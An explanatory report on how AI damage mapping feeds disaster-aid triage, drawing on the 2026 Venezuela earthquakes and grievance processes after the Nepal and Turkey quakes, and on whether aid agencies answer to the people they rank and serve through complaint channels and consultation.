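# Accountability to Affected People When AI Helps Decide Where Disaster Aid Goes

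## How is help allocated after a disaster, and where does AI come in?

Accountability to affected people (AAP) is the aid sector's commitment to inform affected people, listen to them, act on what they say and answer to them. Affected people are those whom an earthquake, storm or flood harms or puts in need, including those who never receive aid. Aid organisations and governments increasingly use AI to map damaged buildings from satellite images and to estimate who is poor, hungry or otherwise in need, two jobs that come before most aid. The results feed into triage, the ranking of places, buildings or people for help when there is not enough for all at once. People usually have no part in how a model scores their homes, so accountability depends on whether they can find out about the scoring, question it and get it changed.

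The 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela are a recent and fairly well documented case. On 24 June, two shocks of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck the north of the country about 40 seconds apart. They were the strongest there in more than 125 years, according to *Supporting the International Response* by UN-SPIDER, the UN programme that supplies satellite data for disaster response. As of mid-July, at least 4,500 people were dead and thousands were missing, according to The Good Newsroom's *'Keep Venezuelans in Your Hearts' After Earthquakes, Says Catholic Relief Worker*.

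*Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (Sanchez, 2026) reported that Microsoft had analysed more than 29,000 buildings in the coastal town of Catia La Mar by 26 June. The company's tool, HASTE, trains a small model for each new disaster from examples that an analyst labels. The analysis later covered about 72,000 buildings along the La Guaira coast. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), the technical report by the Microsoft team that built the tool, states that the model flagged 8,400 buildings as damaged, 12% of those visible, and that the team marked another 3,000 as unknown because cloud hid them.

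Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026) summarises a Microsoft report of 22 September on how the map was used. According to the summary, Catholic Relief Services (CRS), the overseas aid agency of the US Catholic bishops, and its local partner Caritas Venezuela used the analysis to identify heavily affected areas and prioritise assistance. OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, distributed the analysis through its network. This is thin evidence that the map influenced where aid went. The summary does not name any area whose priority changed because of the map, and Caritas also had its own information. Its *SitRep N°4* (2026), dated five days after the earthquakes, draws on field reports from its diocesan network. The map was one of several inputs, and its influence is hard to judge from outside.

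### The path from event to aid

Help usually passes through six steps: initial imagery, rapid assessment, coordination, choice of areas, household lists and delivery. In practice the steps overlap, and in Venezuela several ran at once.

The first step was to get satellite images. On 25 June the UN's training and research institute, acting for OCHA, activated the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, through which space agencies supply images after a disaster. Venezuela's own space agency managed the activation, and UN-SPIDER collected about 120 more images from other providers. AI matters little at this stage, but the images limit every later step. Clouds kept blocking the optical satellites' view, and parts of the area had few images from before the earthquakes for comparison.

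AI is used mostly for rapid assessment, and HASTE was one of several systems. The International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Earthquake in Venezuela* (2026) lists a building-damage layer labelled as AI-generated and human-validated. The UN Satellite Centre has had an AI damage model in operational use since late 2025, and UN Global Pulse, the UN innovation team that led the project, counts 11 deployments in nine countries. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) ran a system called RAPIDA, which combines satellite imagery and AI damage detection with models of the shaking and databases of what was built where. UNDP's *The power of data* (2026) reports that the government had a first analysis within hours. On 26 June UNDP put direct physical damage nationwide at US$6.7 billion and the number of people exposed to at least moderate shaking at 8.6 million, 2.1 million of whom were exposed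 to severe shaking.

Those figures are modelled exposures, and they give little indication of how many people needed a tent. Early estimates also change. On 29 June UNDP estimated that there were 1.2 million tonnes of debris, and by mid-July, using sharper images and on-site checks, it had raised the figure to 2.1 million, an increase of 75%. UNDP had cautioned in every report that the numbers needed field inspection. NASA used radar to estimate that 58,870 buildings were probably damaged or destroyed, though ZOL FM reported that this estimate was preliminary and had not yet been validated. The International Rescue Committee reported more than 750 collapsed buildings. These figures do not contradict HASTE's 8,400, because NASA's estimate covered the whole affected region and the International Rescue Committee's figure covered only collapses, the worst kind of damage. But an official who compares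 the numbers without knowing what each one counts could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Both outside agencies and Venezuelans made maps. A Venezuelan team of mapping specialists began work within hours of the shaking, and volunteers abroad joined them. Cox (2026) describes this effort in *When Nothing Was Clear, Venezuelans Built a Shared Map of the Damage*, published on the website of the mapping-software company Esri.

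Someone then has to combine all this information. According to ACNUR (2026), the UN refugee agency, the government led the response in coordination with OCHA, other UN agencies, partner organisations and community networks. OCHA sent a coordination team and set up an analysis cell, and so many organisations were involved that the cell needed a separate subgroup for satellite imagery. When organisations share a map at this step, the warnings that came with it can get lost. UN-SPIDER notes that the apparently low damage in central Valencia in one radar analysis might conceal severe damage, because rubble can mask the signal. An organisation that received the map without that note could have wrongly given central Valencia a lower priority.

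The next step is choosing which areas to help. CRS, Caritas and the drafters of the government's recovery plans all used AI-assisted analysis at this stage. UNDP reports that RAPIDA's outputs helped the drafters prioritise municipalities and direct engineering teams. Some tools produce the ranking themselves. NC State News' *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts* (2026) describes one that predicts which neighbourhoods rescuers should search first after a hurricane.

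Agencies can also rank areas by how deprived they were before the disaster. *Better crisis data, faster recovery*, by UNDP's head of assessments, Qehaja, explains that after two cyclones hit Madagascar in February 2026, UNDP looked for areas where people already had poor housing and little access to services. A district with many wrecked but well-insured houses could come first on a damage ranking and low on a ranking by prior deprivation. Both rankings could be accurate, so choosing between them is a judgement about who should come first, which no test of a model can settle.

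Within the chosen areas, agency staff, local officials or community leaders draw up lists of households. AI has a smaller part here, though it is moving closer to household decisions. Models that estimate poverty or hunger from satellite or phone data can help decide who qualifies for aid. In Venezuela, UNDP and the government began flying drones over the priority areas in early July to build three-dimensional models in which each structure can be given its own damage category, inspection status and repairability assessment. The imagery supports field evaluations of which flats are safe to return to and which buildings must be demolished. UNDP describes this as help for inspectors, and its account does not mention a model choosing families. Still, a damage category for one building is much closer to a decision about one household than a map that shades whole municipalities. Household lists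 also have weaknesses that predate AI, and the Cáritas Venezuela report includes a warning about inadequate systems for registering victims and tracing the missing.

Delivery is the last stage, and AI barely appears in these accounts of it. World Vision's *Venezuela earthquakes* reports reaching 44,252 people in 6,543 households. Caritas international's *100 Tage nach Erdbeben* reports about 130,000 people reached in the first hundred days, with a recovery programme starting for another 66,000. Figures like these count the people an organisation reached, without showing how many more it should have reached.

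### Areas and households

Triage of areas and decisions about households can go wrong in different ways, and people often discuss them as if they were one thing.

If an agency ranks a neighbourhood too low, everyone there waits, whatever the state of their own house. Nobody receives a refusal, because nobody applied, and the residents may not know that a ranking exists. No family has a case file to correct, so the remedy would be to reassess the whole neighbourhood by getting a second image, sending an assessment team, or taking seriously a phone call from a parish or a mayor. This has to happen fast, because correcting a search-and-rescue ranking does little good after a week.

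Now suppose the agency picks the right neighbourhood but leaves one family off the list. The family can see that their neighbours are getting food parcels. Someone wrote the list, and an inspector can check the family's claim in person. The remedy is individual redress, which means the agency corrects the decision and makes up for what the family lost in the meantime.

The two errors also compound. Registration teams use the area ranking to decide where to go, so families in an overlooked neighbourhood are never considered for the list. Even a well-run complaints desk in the distribution queue will not receive their complaints, because they are not in the queue.

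### Counting the errors

Suppose an earthquake damages 2,000 of a town's 10,000 buildings, and a damage map of the town has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.86, the two standard measures for such maps. Robinson and colleagues report those values for a 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, where on-site inspections provided the ground truth. They give neither measure in their account of the Venezuelan response.

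| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Undamaged | about 260 | about 7,740 | 8,000 |
| Total | about 1,860 | about 8,140 | 10,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of damaged buildings that the map flags. Here the map flags 1,600 of 2,000, or 0.80, and misses the other 400. Precision is the share of flagged buildings that are actually damaged. Here that is 1,600 of about 1,860, or 0.86, and the remaining 260 or so are false alarms. Specificity is the share of undamaged buildings that the map leaves unflagged, here 7,740 of 8,000, or 0.97.

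These measures can give very different impressions of the same map. The town's map classifies 93% of buildings correctly, but a map that flagged nothing would still get 80% right, because most buildings are standing, and it would find no damage. A model that flags few buildings can also easily achieve high specificity. Recall is the measure that matters for the people in the 400 missed buildings.

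An exclusion error means leaving out someone who should have received help. If the map misses a damaged building, this can happen when the agency relies on the map and no later step catches the mistake. Exclusion errors also occur when the map is right, because a family in an undamaged house can still lose its income or water supply. Buildings marked unknown add another risk, because people can easily mistake a blank patch on the map for an undamaged area.

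The effect of the 400 misses on the triage of areas depends on where they are. If the map misses a fifth of the damaged buildings in every neighbourhood, the ranking of neighbourhoods stays the same. But suppose the town has an old quarter with 500 damaged buildings and a new estate with 300. In the old quarter, many walls have failed under roofs that look intact from above, so the map flags only 200 of the 500. It flags 280 of the 300 on the estate and 1,120 of the 1,200 in the rest of the town. The total is still 1,600, so recall for the town is still 0.80, but the estate now ranks above the old quarter, which means that a single accuracy figure for a whole city cannot rule out errors in how its neighbourhoods are ranked.

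The balance between misses and false alarms is partly a matter of choice. HASTE gives each building a damaged fraction, and whoever uses the map decides how high that fraction must be before a building counts as damaged. A lower cut-off catches more of the 400 but raises more false alarms, so the choice allocates risk between people. When an agency is deciding where to send assessment teams, 260 wasted visits seem acceptable in return for finding more damaged homes. A false alarm would be much more serious if the same flags decided who received a rebuilding grant or whose house to demolish.

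### Who answers to whom

In a widely used definition from his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An agency that publishes its methods is transparent, and one that runs a survey is listening, but by this definition neither is accountable unless somebody can question it, judge its answers and impose consequences.

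Donors can usually hold an aid agency to account. A government that funds an agency has a grant agreement that requires the agency to report how it used the money. The government can send auditors, reject a report and give the next grant to someone else. A family in the old quarter of the invented town has none of these powers. It signed no agreement, and it may not know which agency passed it over. It did not pay for the aid, so it cannot take its money elsewhere, and its anger does not reduce the agency's budget. Well-meaning staff can soften this imbalance but cannot remove it, because it comes from who holds the money.

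The Venezuelan documents show the same focus on funders and partners. Robinson and colleagues explain that HASTE's confidence intervals let a partner attach an uncertainty to the headline count it reports "upward". UNDP writes that its figures helped it produce briefings and proposals and make the case to its partners for early recovery. World Vision sets its delivery totals beside an appeal for donations. None of this is improper, because aid depends on funding, and the International Rescue Committee points out that recent cuts to humanitarian aid have made the response harder. But the numbers go to ministries, UN agencies and funders, and UNDP's account mentions affected people mainly as families waiting to learn whether their homes are safe.

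Accountability to donors gives recipients some indirect protection, because donors want aid to reach the right people. A donor that asks how many damaged homes a map missed is asking on behalf of the people in them. But donors learn most of what they know from the agencies' own reports, and a count of people reached leaves out those the agency never reached. A donor with the power to act on an error may therefore not learn of it, even though the family affected knows.

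Open data gives affected people a limited way to check damage assessments. Microsoft's lab releases its damage layers on the Humanitarian Data Exchange, OCHA's public data site. A resident of Catia La Mar with an internet connection and some skill with maps could, in principle, look up her own building. If its back wall had fallen into the street and the data did not flag the building as damaged, she would have good evidence of a mistake, but publishing the data does not oblige anyone to reply to her.

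## What happens when affected people complain or give feedback?

Nobody has to answer a resident who spots a mistake in a published damage map. But aid organisations have made general promises to hear complaints about aid and act on them, and those promises apply even when an AI model contributed to the decision.

The heads of the main UN aid agencies and of the large Red Cross and NGO networks meet as the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC). In 2011 they adopted five commitments on accountability, which they revised into four in 2017: leadership; participation and partnership; information, feedback and action; and results. Complaints fall under the third. In IASC's *Commitments on Accountability to Affected People* (2017), the heads promise mechanisms that "inform and listen to communities, address feedback and lead to corrective action". They also agree to be held accountable for progress,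 but the text sets no penalty for failure and gives nobody the role of judging them, which Bovens calls the forum. The heads renewed the pledge in 2022. According to IASC (2024), accountability to affected people should become a key measure of how well the UN's senior humanitarian officials in each country do their jobs.

The Core Humanitarian Standard (CHS) goes into more detail. It is a voluntary standard, dating from 2014, and aid organisations can measure themselves against it or have an outside auditor do so. The current edition, CHS Alliance, Groupe URD and Sphere's *Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability* (2024), has nine commitments with numbered requirements. These matter most to somebody with a complaint:

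| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 | Regularly share relevant and timely information, in languages and formats that people can use |
| 2.2 | Use fair, impartial and transparent criteria to decide whom it supports |
| 5.1 | Provide safe and accessible ways for every group in a community to give feedback and complain |
| 5.3 | Check that people know how to complain and how it will deal with complaints |
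| 5.4 | Manage, investigate, address or refer complaints |
| 5.6 | Have an organisation-wide approach to acting on complaints in a timely and appropriate way |
| 7.1, 7.3 | Listen and respond to feedback, and use it in decisions |
| 7.4 | Tell people what it learned from feedback and what it changed |

No clause mentions AI, but clause 2.2 would cover an agency that ranks districts by damage score, because the score is then one of its criteria. Under the glossary, private companies and public authorities can also apply the standard, so a firm that produces damage maps could adopt it. Enforcement is the weak point, because the standard doesn't define "timely" in days or give complainants the right to a second opinion from outside the organisation.

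Take-up is also uneven. CHS Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that 194 organisations had completed a verification against the standard by the end of 2025. CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026) notes that the largest aid organisations are still not among them.

### Following one complaint

Suppose a woman in the old quarter of the invented town has a collapsed back wall that the damage map does not show. No assessment team has come to her street, and she does not know that the map exists. A complaint from her would have to pass through six stages (channel, logging, sorting, referral, decision and reply), and it could be lost at any of them.

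To complain or give feedback, people need a channel they can use, such as a hotline, a help desk or a chat service. They also have to know about it, have access to a phone if it requires one, and think it is worth contacting. Lina Alhaj, a board member of CHS Alliance, the membership body that promotes the Core Humanitarian Standard, warns in its *Whose Perspective is in the Room?* against reading silence as satisfaction, because people may have concerns and no safe way to raise them. Maubert, Kemp and Haykowska report in *Equipping communities for accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* that people with little power in their own society, including women, people with disabilities, older adults and displaced people, seldom expect anyone to listen to them. Their evidence comes from 12 interviews and two workshops with practitioners in early 2026, so it shows whom aid workers believe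 they are not hearing from. Surveying those people directly would provide stronger evidence.

If she does call and say that her house is damaged and nobody has come, the operator may well log a request for shelter. That record is accurate as far as it goes, but it leaves out any complaint about how the agency chose its areas. She could hardly have made that complaint, since nobody had told her about the map.

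Staff or software then sort the records by topic and urgency. An allegation of sexual exploitation should go to trained investigators, and a complaint about a late food parcel should go to the logistics team. Maubert and colleagues found that organisations designed most hotlines, text lines and complaint boxes for operational problems such as late distributions, and that ways to dispute data are rare. So her record will probably join a long list of shelter requests.

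The agency that runs the hotline may not have made the map or the ranking. It can refer the complaint elsewhere, which clause 5.4 accepts as a way of handling it, but the complaint can stall at each handover. Local staff often lack the access rights to correct a central database, and once data has passed to a partner or a company, the agency may have no control over it. Maubert and colleagues heard of a case in Ukraine in which people whose applications for international aid were unsuccessful automatically became ineligible for national support too. They could not appeal or get their details removed from the international database.

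Eventually someone with the authority to send an assessment team has to look at the case. A call about a broken wall means one household to visit, but if fifty people call from the same few streets, the map may be wrong about the whole quarter. Staff will notice this only if they compare the complaints with the map, and complaints seem to be rarely used this way. *Accountability to affected populations*, a review that drew on interviews with aid organisations, found that complaints tend to concern small matters such as the quality of goods, and that organisations struggle to use them in designing programmes. Funders have often already decided what support an organisation can offer, so its staff may be unable to act on a complaint even when they agree with it.

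Someone then has to tell the caller the outcome. Otherwise, she cannot know whether she was refused or her record was lost, and she has little reason to call again.

After a large disaster she might also have to choose between several hotlines, because each agency tends to set up its own. The same review found that parallel channels confuse people and scatter their reports, so no single agency sees the fifty calls together, which is the main argument for a shared channel. In Nepal, agencies ran an Inter-Agency Common Feedback Project, which IASC (2016) includes in its survey of such efforts. STAIT's *Leadership on Accountability to Affected People* (2017), a briefing for the officials who lead responses in each country, also treats complaint channels as part of those officials' job, not only that of individual agencies.

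A shared line saves people from working out which agency to call, and it makes patterns in feedback easier to see. It also makes referral more important, because the people who answer it usually have no aid to hand out and no power over the agencies that do. The review found little progress towards feedback mechanisms that cover everything agencies do in an area.

### How often complaints lead anywhere

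The broadest data describe organisations' systems rather than what happens to individual complaints. Organisations that use the CHS receive a score for each commitment, either from their own staff or from independent auditors. CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2022* (2022) averaged the results of 95 organisations verified between 2015 and 2021, and coordination scored highest. Complaints handling has had the lowest average score of all the commitments, in both self-assessments and independent audits. CHS Alliance's *HAR 2020 Executive Summary* (2020) adds that organisations are generally better at establishing policies than at putting them into practice. A typical verified organisation therefore probably has a complaints policy that works less well in practice than on paper. These organisations volunteered to be verified, so they may well perform better than average.

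The 2026 report from CHS Alliance, which uses data from more than 200 organisations, finds that organisations that measure themselves repeatedly become more accountable and improve most in the hardest areas. Measurement may not be the only cause, because organisations that keep coming back for audits probably care more about accountability to begin with. The report also concludes that standards, mechanisms and reporting requirements have multiplied without consistently changing behaviour.

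Part of the difficulty is that hotlines are easy to count, so donors and agencies often take having one as a sign of accountability. *Accountability to affected populations* calls this a relatively poor proxy. ALNAP's *State of the Humanitarian System 2022* (2022), a periodic review of the whole sector, found that most mechanisms for engaging with communities centre on feedback rather than redress. That is a large gap for the woman in the old quarter, who wants her house inspected. In GPPi's interview *Meg Sattler on Real Accountability to Affected People* (2026), Sattler argues that donors pay major agencies to set up mechanisms that let them tick a box while they keep control of the money and the story.

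Donors' behaviour helps explain this. Aid workers interviewed for *Accountability to affected populations* said that donors step in when an agency falls short on financial control or targets, but not on accountability to affected people, and that staff behave accordingly. But according to CHS Alliance's annual report, the British foreign ministry has announced that it will recognise CHS certification in its checks on the organisations it funds. This gives organisations a practical reason to seek an audit, although an audit examines systems and does not reopen individual cases.

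Funding cuts have since made this harder. Humanitarian funding fell from a record $47.5 billion in 2022 to an estimated $33.3 billion in 2025, and 64 million fewer people received aid in 2025 than in 2024, according to Federalna's report on ALNAP's 2026 review, *Humanitarni sistem pred jednim od najvećih slomova od Drugog svjetskog rata* (2026). The sector lost up to 23% of its jobs in 2025. The UN has responded mainly by narrowing its response plans to the people with the most acute needs, a change Lilly and Pearson (2026) describe in *Hyper-Prioritisation No Longer Makes Sense. Here's Why*.

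Organisations were quick to cut jobs that involve talking to affected people. *Cut to the Core* (Wood, 2025) reports a survey of 55 organisations by CHS Alliance and Sphere, another standards body. Three quarters had fewer community-facing workers, three quarters had gaps among monitoring and accountability staff, and 49% had lost safeguarding capacity. Three quarters also worried that the cuts would make it harder for them to handle complaints safely. The survey was small, and organisations that are losing money have reason to stress the damage. But CHS Alliance's 2026 report also found that community engagement and safeguarding were among the first functions organisations cut.

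Narrower targeting leaves more people out and makes each wrongly low ranking more harmful, while fewer staff remain to hear complaints. A fall in recorded complaints after such cuts would be almost no evidence of better aid, because it could just as easily come from unanswered phones.

### Who benefits from digital feedback?

The media scholar Mirca Madianou has argued that digital feedback mainly benefits the organisations that collect it. She and her colleagues spent a year studying the recovery from Typhoon Haiyan, which struck the Philippines in November 2013. In *The Appearance of Accountability* (2016), they found that agencies had come to treat accountability as collecting feedback, increasingly through mobile phones. The agencies gave the results to donors as evidence of impact but did not share them with the communities that had supplied the feedback. On this view, an agency can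 show donors that it listens by logging a complaint, whether or not anyone resolves it. Her 2024 book *Technocolonialism* extends the criticism to digital technology in aid more generally, which she argues reproduces colonial inequalities.

The fieldwork covered one disaster, more than ten years ago, and some agencies have surely improved since. But the incentive it identified remains. Aid workers described the same incentive when they explained which failings donors punish.

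Practitioners have accepted much of the criticism of digital feedback tools. In *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities*, Pierluigi, de France and Weiss cite Madianou's book and warn that these tools can make participation washing look modern and inclusive. Participation washing is consultation that lends legitimacy to a decision it could not change. They defend the tools because these can reach people whom a help desk does not. Voice messages and speech recognition help those who cannot read, and a chat service is open at night. They give the example of Lebanon, where many users of a chatbot run by the charity Solidarités International preferred it to human staff on certain topics. The charity chose not to let generative AI talk to users, so the bot follows a decision tree and sends messages that staff have written and checked.

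The Lebanese example shows that people will use a bot, but not whether their complaints get resolved. Pierluigi and colleagues insist that people must also be able to reach a human about a right, a protection concern or a sensitive situation, and be able to understand decisions, challenge them and get a response. Madianou objected that the response did not come, so the two sides disagree less about what accountability requires than about whether agencies with digital tools will provide it.

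Agencies now also use AI to process the complaints they receive. Software can transcribe voice messages, translate them and sort them by topic, as on the UN refugee agency's feedback platform in Jordan. This can make it more likely that someone reads a complaint, especially one in a language that few staff speak. But it speeds up only the logging and sorting, and staff still have to investigate, for example by visiting a damaged house. More people should get an answer if the agency spends the time it saves on investigating cases, but if it uses the software to replace staff it can no longer afford, sorted complaints will pile up waiting for a decision.

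Sorting errors can also cause an organisation to miss a complaint. Pierluigi and colleagues point out that AI influences which messages an organisation treats as priorities. A system that groups messages by theme would probably put "nobody has come to our street" with thousands of other requests for help, even though the message may be the only sign that the area ranking is wrong.

### Nepal: hundreds of thousands of grievances

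Better evidence on redress comes from governments that let people contest an official finding about their own house. In Nepal and Turkey, human surveyors made the findings, so those two cases also show how many disputes to expect without an AI model.

Two earthquakes in April and May 2015 killed 8,856 people in Nepal and destroyed 602,257 private houses, according to Amnesty International's *What I Want Is for the Government to Help* (2017). The National Reconstruction Authority ran the rebuilding, and a household survey determined who would receive a housing grant. In the districts of Gorkha and Dolakha, the survey produced far fewer beneficiaries than earlier lists had. The Asia Foundation's *Nepal Government Distribution* (2016) found that opposition was stronger in Dolakha, where the numbers had fallen more sharply, and that people there obstructed the signing of grant agreements across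 the district. In Gorkha, officials promised to record and address grievances on official forms, which helped to settle some of the protests before it was clear what would come of the grievances.

The Himalayan Times' *NRA flooded with 73,187 complaints* gave an early total for 11 districts, including 15,027 complaints from Dolakha. By July 2017 the NRA had received 207,861 complaints and found 35,229 households eligible as a result, equal to about 17% of the number of complaints (Nepali Sansar, 2017). myRepublica's *Earthquake Housing Reconstruction Program* later counted 306,858 complaints, compared with 1,036,568 households surveyed. UNDRR's *Nepal's corruption-free reconstruction effort* gives the highest count, 437,662 complaints, and reports that 32,736 beneficiaries were added to the list, equal to about 7% of that count.

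The largest of these counts shows fewer successful households than the July 2017 count, perhaps because finding a household eligible and adding it to the list were separate steps. The success rate is also not the survey's error rate, because some households may have complained more than once, some complainants did not qualify under the rules, and some cases were still open. Even so, an on-the-ground survey had wrongly left out more than 32,000 households, and they got onto the list because they could complain. On-site inspection is the best ground truth available for judging a damage map, but it can also be wrong.

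Official claims about resolved complaints also need careful reading. In July 2017 the NRA announced that it had "addressed" 31,979 pending grievances, as reported in The Kathmandu Post's *NRA says 31,979 pending grievances addressed* (2017). It had decided to add 3,898 households to the list, send 15,453 for a field survey, and carry out another survey of 12,628 that it had missed earlier. These figures add up to 31,979, so for 88% of the households, "addressed" apparently meant only that the NRA had decided to survey them.

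None of these counts includes the time from filing to decision, but the waits were clearly long. The NRA told local officials to deal with outstanding issues by the end of August 2017, 28 months after the first earthquake. CIJ Nepal's *Housing grant process in disarray* found many victims who had waited more than 21 months without receiving any money to rebuild. Part of the delay came from passing cases upwards, as in the invented town. The Kathmandu Post's *Elusive government grants* (2018) describes local representatives and residents complaining to a visiting NRA team that its district offices behaved like "post offices", forwarding grievances to Kathmandu when they had the authority to settle them.

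People could use the grievance procedure to correct mistakes in how the eligibility rules were applied, but not to change the rules themselves. Amnesty International reported that landless survivors were not eligible for reconstruction aid at all, so they would have been turned away even if the survey had been free of errors and complaints had been handled quickly. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group later judged in *The World Bank Group in Nepal, 2014-23* that the bank's housing project had built resilient homes but had given too little attention to its poorest beneficiaries.

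### Turkey: a month to object

Turkey's environment ministry worked much faster after the earthquakes of 6 February 2023. By 5 March its teams had inspected more than 1.7 million buildings, according to Bianet's *Over 227,000 buildings collapsed, severely damaged in Türkiye after quakes*. At over 60,000 buildings a day, some mistakes were inevitable, so the chance to ask for a second inspection mattered a great deal.

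Owners could at least find out what the inspectors had decided. Six days after the earthquakes, the minister told residents that they could look up their building on the government's online portal and go home if it had little or no damage, according to Duvar English's *Turkish minister says citizens can live in homes*. AFAD, the country's disaster agency, told parliament in *7/4362 Esas Numaralı Yazılı Soru Önergesi* (2023) that officials published the damage lists online and posted them locally for one month, during which owners could object. These owners had much more than the woman in the old quarter has, because each had a specific finding to dispute and a deadline for disputing it.

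A wrong rating could be dangerous as well as expensive. Gergerlioğlu, a member of parliament, passed on a complaint from an owner in İskenderun that inspectors had recorded their home as undamaged despite its cracked walls and damaged columns. He asked how many people had objected to such findings, and whether any building rated undamaged had collapsed in the further earthquakes of 20 February. According to a question published by TBMM, the Turkish parliament, the ministry rated state-built homes in Antakya's Akasya neighbourhood as slightly damaged, but court-appointed experts then found heavy damage. Some owners still could not claim replacement housing because the official record had not changed. Both accounts are allegations by politicians, though the Antakya one refers to court experts' findings and so rests on more than an owner's word.

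It is hard to establish how common cases like Akasya were. In Çevre, Şehircilik ve İklim Değişikliği Bakanlığı's *Yazılı Soru Önergeleri*, the environment ministry recorded 117,053 buildings as slightly damaged and 140,363 as undamaged in Hatay, the province that includes both Antakya and İskenderun. Together these made up almost three quarters of its findings for the province. The ministry's reply does not include how many owners objected, how many of them succeeded or how long they waited.

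## Has consulting communities changed what aid organisations do?

Turkish owners could object only after inspectors had rated their homes. Consultation should come earlier, while an agency is still choosing what to provide and where, and the aid sector has made a formal promise about that too. *The Grand Bargain at Five Years* (2021), by the think tank ODI, reports that 18 donor countries and 16 international aid organisations agreed the Grand Bargain at the World Humanitarian Summit in Istanbul in May 2016. It is a voluntary set of 51 commitments to make aid more efficient.

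One part of the deal, titled "participation revolution", committed donors and aid organisations to coordinate how they engage communities and to link feedback to corrective action (IASC, *A participation revolution*). Donors also promised flexible funding, so that agencies could change a programme when people asked for something else. The only commitment with a deadline was that, by the end of 2017, every humanitarian response plan would show "analysis and consideration of inputs from affected communities". In these plans, the UN and its partners set out a country's needs and their own budget. A planner could meet the requirement by adding a page about focus groups to an otherwise unchanged plan.

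### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, an American planner who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, offered a way to tell such promises apart in her 1969 article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Her ladder has eight rungs, ranked by how much power residents have over the result. Arnstein did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because residents may speak but the powerful still decide. Residents share in the decision only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

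Four of these levels are enough to sort most of what aid agencies do. In the invented town, where the damage map ranks the old quarter too low, they would look like this:

| Level | What happens after the earthquake | Who decides which area comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The agency posts the order in which it will assess neighbourhoods, with its reasons | The agency |
| Consulting | Staff hold a meeting in the old quarter and hear about collapsed walls under intact roofs | The agency, which may ignore the meeting |
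| Partnership | A committee of residents and staff sets the order, and neither side can change it alone | Both |
| Control | A residents' federation holds the assessment budget and hires the engineers | The residents |

By this measure, the participation revolution was mostly a promise to consult. Under its text, decisions should respond to people's views, but affected people get no vote, seat or budget.

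A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder of participation is not always better. In the first days after a disaster, when people may be searching for relatives, the *Participation Handbook for Humanitarian Field Workers* accepts that saving lives can outweigh the benefits of participation, but it still asks agencies to tell people what they are doing and to let people challenge it. Arnstein also admitted that her ladder treats residents as a single bloc, although they disagree with one another.

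### What the reviews found

The first independent review, by the Berlin research institute GPPi (2017), counted how many signatories reported taking any action on each group of commitments. More than 45% reported action on each of cash aid, simpler reporting and localisation (passing money and authority to local organisations), compared with 35% or fewer on participation and on earmarking (tying a grant to a particular use). Donors were therefore doing little about earmarking, the restriction that most limits an agency's freedom to act on what communities tell it. *Grand Bargain*, a commentary by CHS Alliance, which had advised on the participation commitments, adds that links between participation and the other groups were also weak.

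ODI's 2021 review found some progress under every heading. By then the signatories were reorganising the agreement, and they merged localisation and participation into a single priority. Metcalfe-Hough, Fenton and Manji (2023) reported "some important progress" under the new arrangement in 2022. A drawback of the merger is that localisation does not guarantee participation. A national charity with a seat at a meeting is closer to flood survivors than an office in Geneva is, but it too may not have consulted them.

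Most of this evidence comes from signatories' reports on their own activity. Even on that generous basis, accountability to affected people always scores lowest of the outcomes, Meg Sattler told GPPi in 2026. Sattler heads Ground Truth Solutions, which surveys people in crises about the aid around them. Its name does not refer to the site inspections that test damage maps. The organisation has worked in 35 countries and heard from more than 100,000 people, according to WACC's *How frontline communities can drive a better and fairer humanitarian response*.

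### What people say about their influence

OCHA commissioned the most useful of these surveys for comparing countries. *Listening is not enough* (Shea and Sattler, 2022) draws on interviews with about 13,000 people in nine countries, plus data from north-west Syria. Interviewers asked whether it was important that people in the community could influence how aid is provided, and then whether they actually could. They asked similar pairs of questions about information and spending. People answered on a five-point scale, and the gap between the two answers measures how far aid falls short of what they expect.

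| Question | Where | Say it is important | Say it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people in your community influence aid? | Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Central African Republic | 94% and 80% | 36% |
| Do you feel informed about available aid? | Haiti | 98% | 14% |
| Do you know how agencies spend money in your area? | Haiti | 94% | 2% |

Haiti comes closest to a disaster case. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake hit the south of the country in August 2021, and interviewers phoned 1,251 people in the last quarter of that year. One man in Les Cayes, in the earthquake zone, said of aid organisations, "They only come to distribute aid to the stadium without having any meetings." Only 144 of the Haitian respondents had received aid, which helps explain why so few knew where the money went. But a survey of recipients alone would have missed the others, including people wrongly excluded from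 aid. In six of the nine countries, everyone sampled had received aid. A woman in Somalia complained that agencies, too, question those who benefited and rarely those who did not.

Across the countries surveyed, fewer than half of respondents knew how organisations decide who gets aid. People can also feel informed without knowing important details. Among people who received cash or vouchers in Nigeria, 95% said they felt informed, but only 34% knew when the payments would end.

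If consultation worked, people who had been consulted should be more likely to think they could influence aid. In the survey, Shea and Sattler found a strong link of this kind only in Burkina Faso, where the correlation was 0.45. Elsewhere, having been consulted was a poor predictor of whether a person felt any influence. More meetings of the same kind would therefore probably not make more people feel they can influence aid.

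These perceptions could be wrong, since an agency might change a plan after a meeting without telling the people who attended. People may also readily agree that influence is important when an interviewer asks, which would widen the measured gap. Not everyone agrees, however. The chair of a Nigerian camp thought it improper to tell someone who had come to help how to do it. The 2022 ALNAP review found that some communities wanted more say over needs assessments, while others thought the existing consultations invasive or embarrassing.

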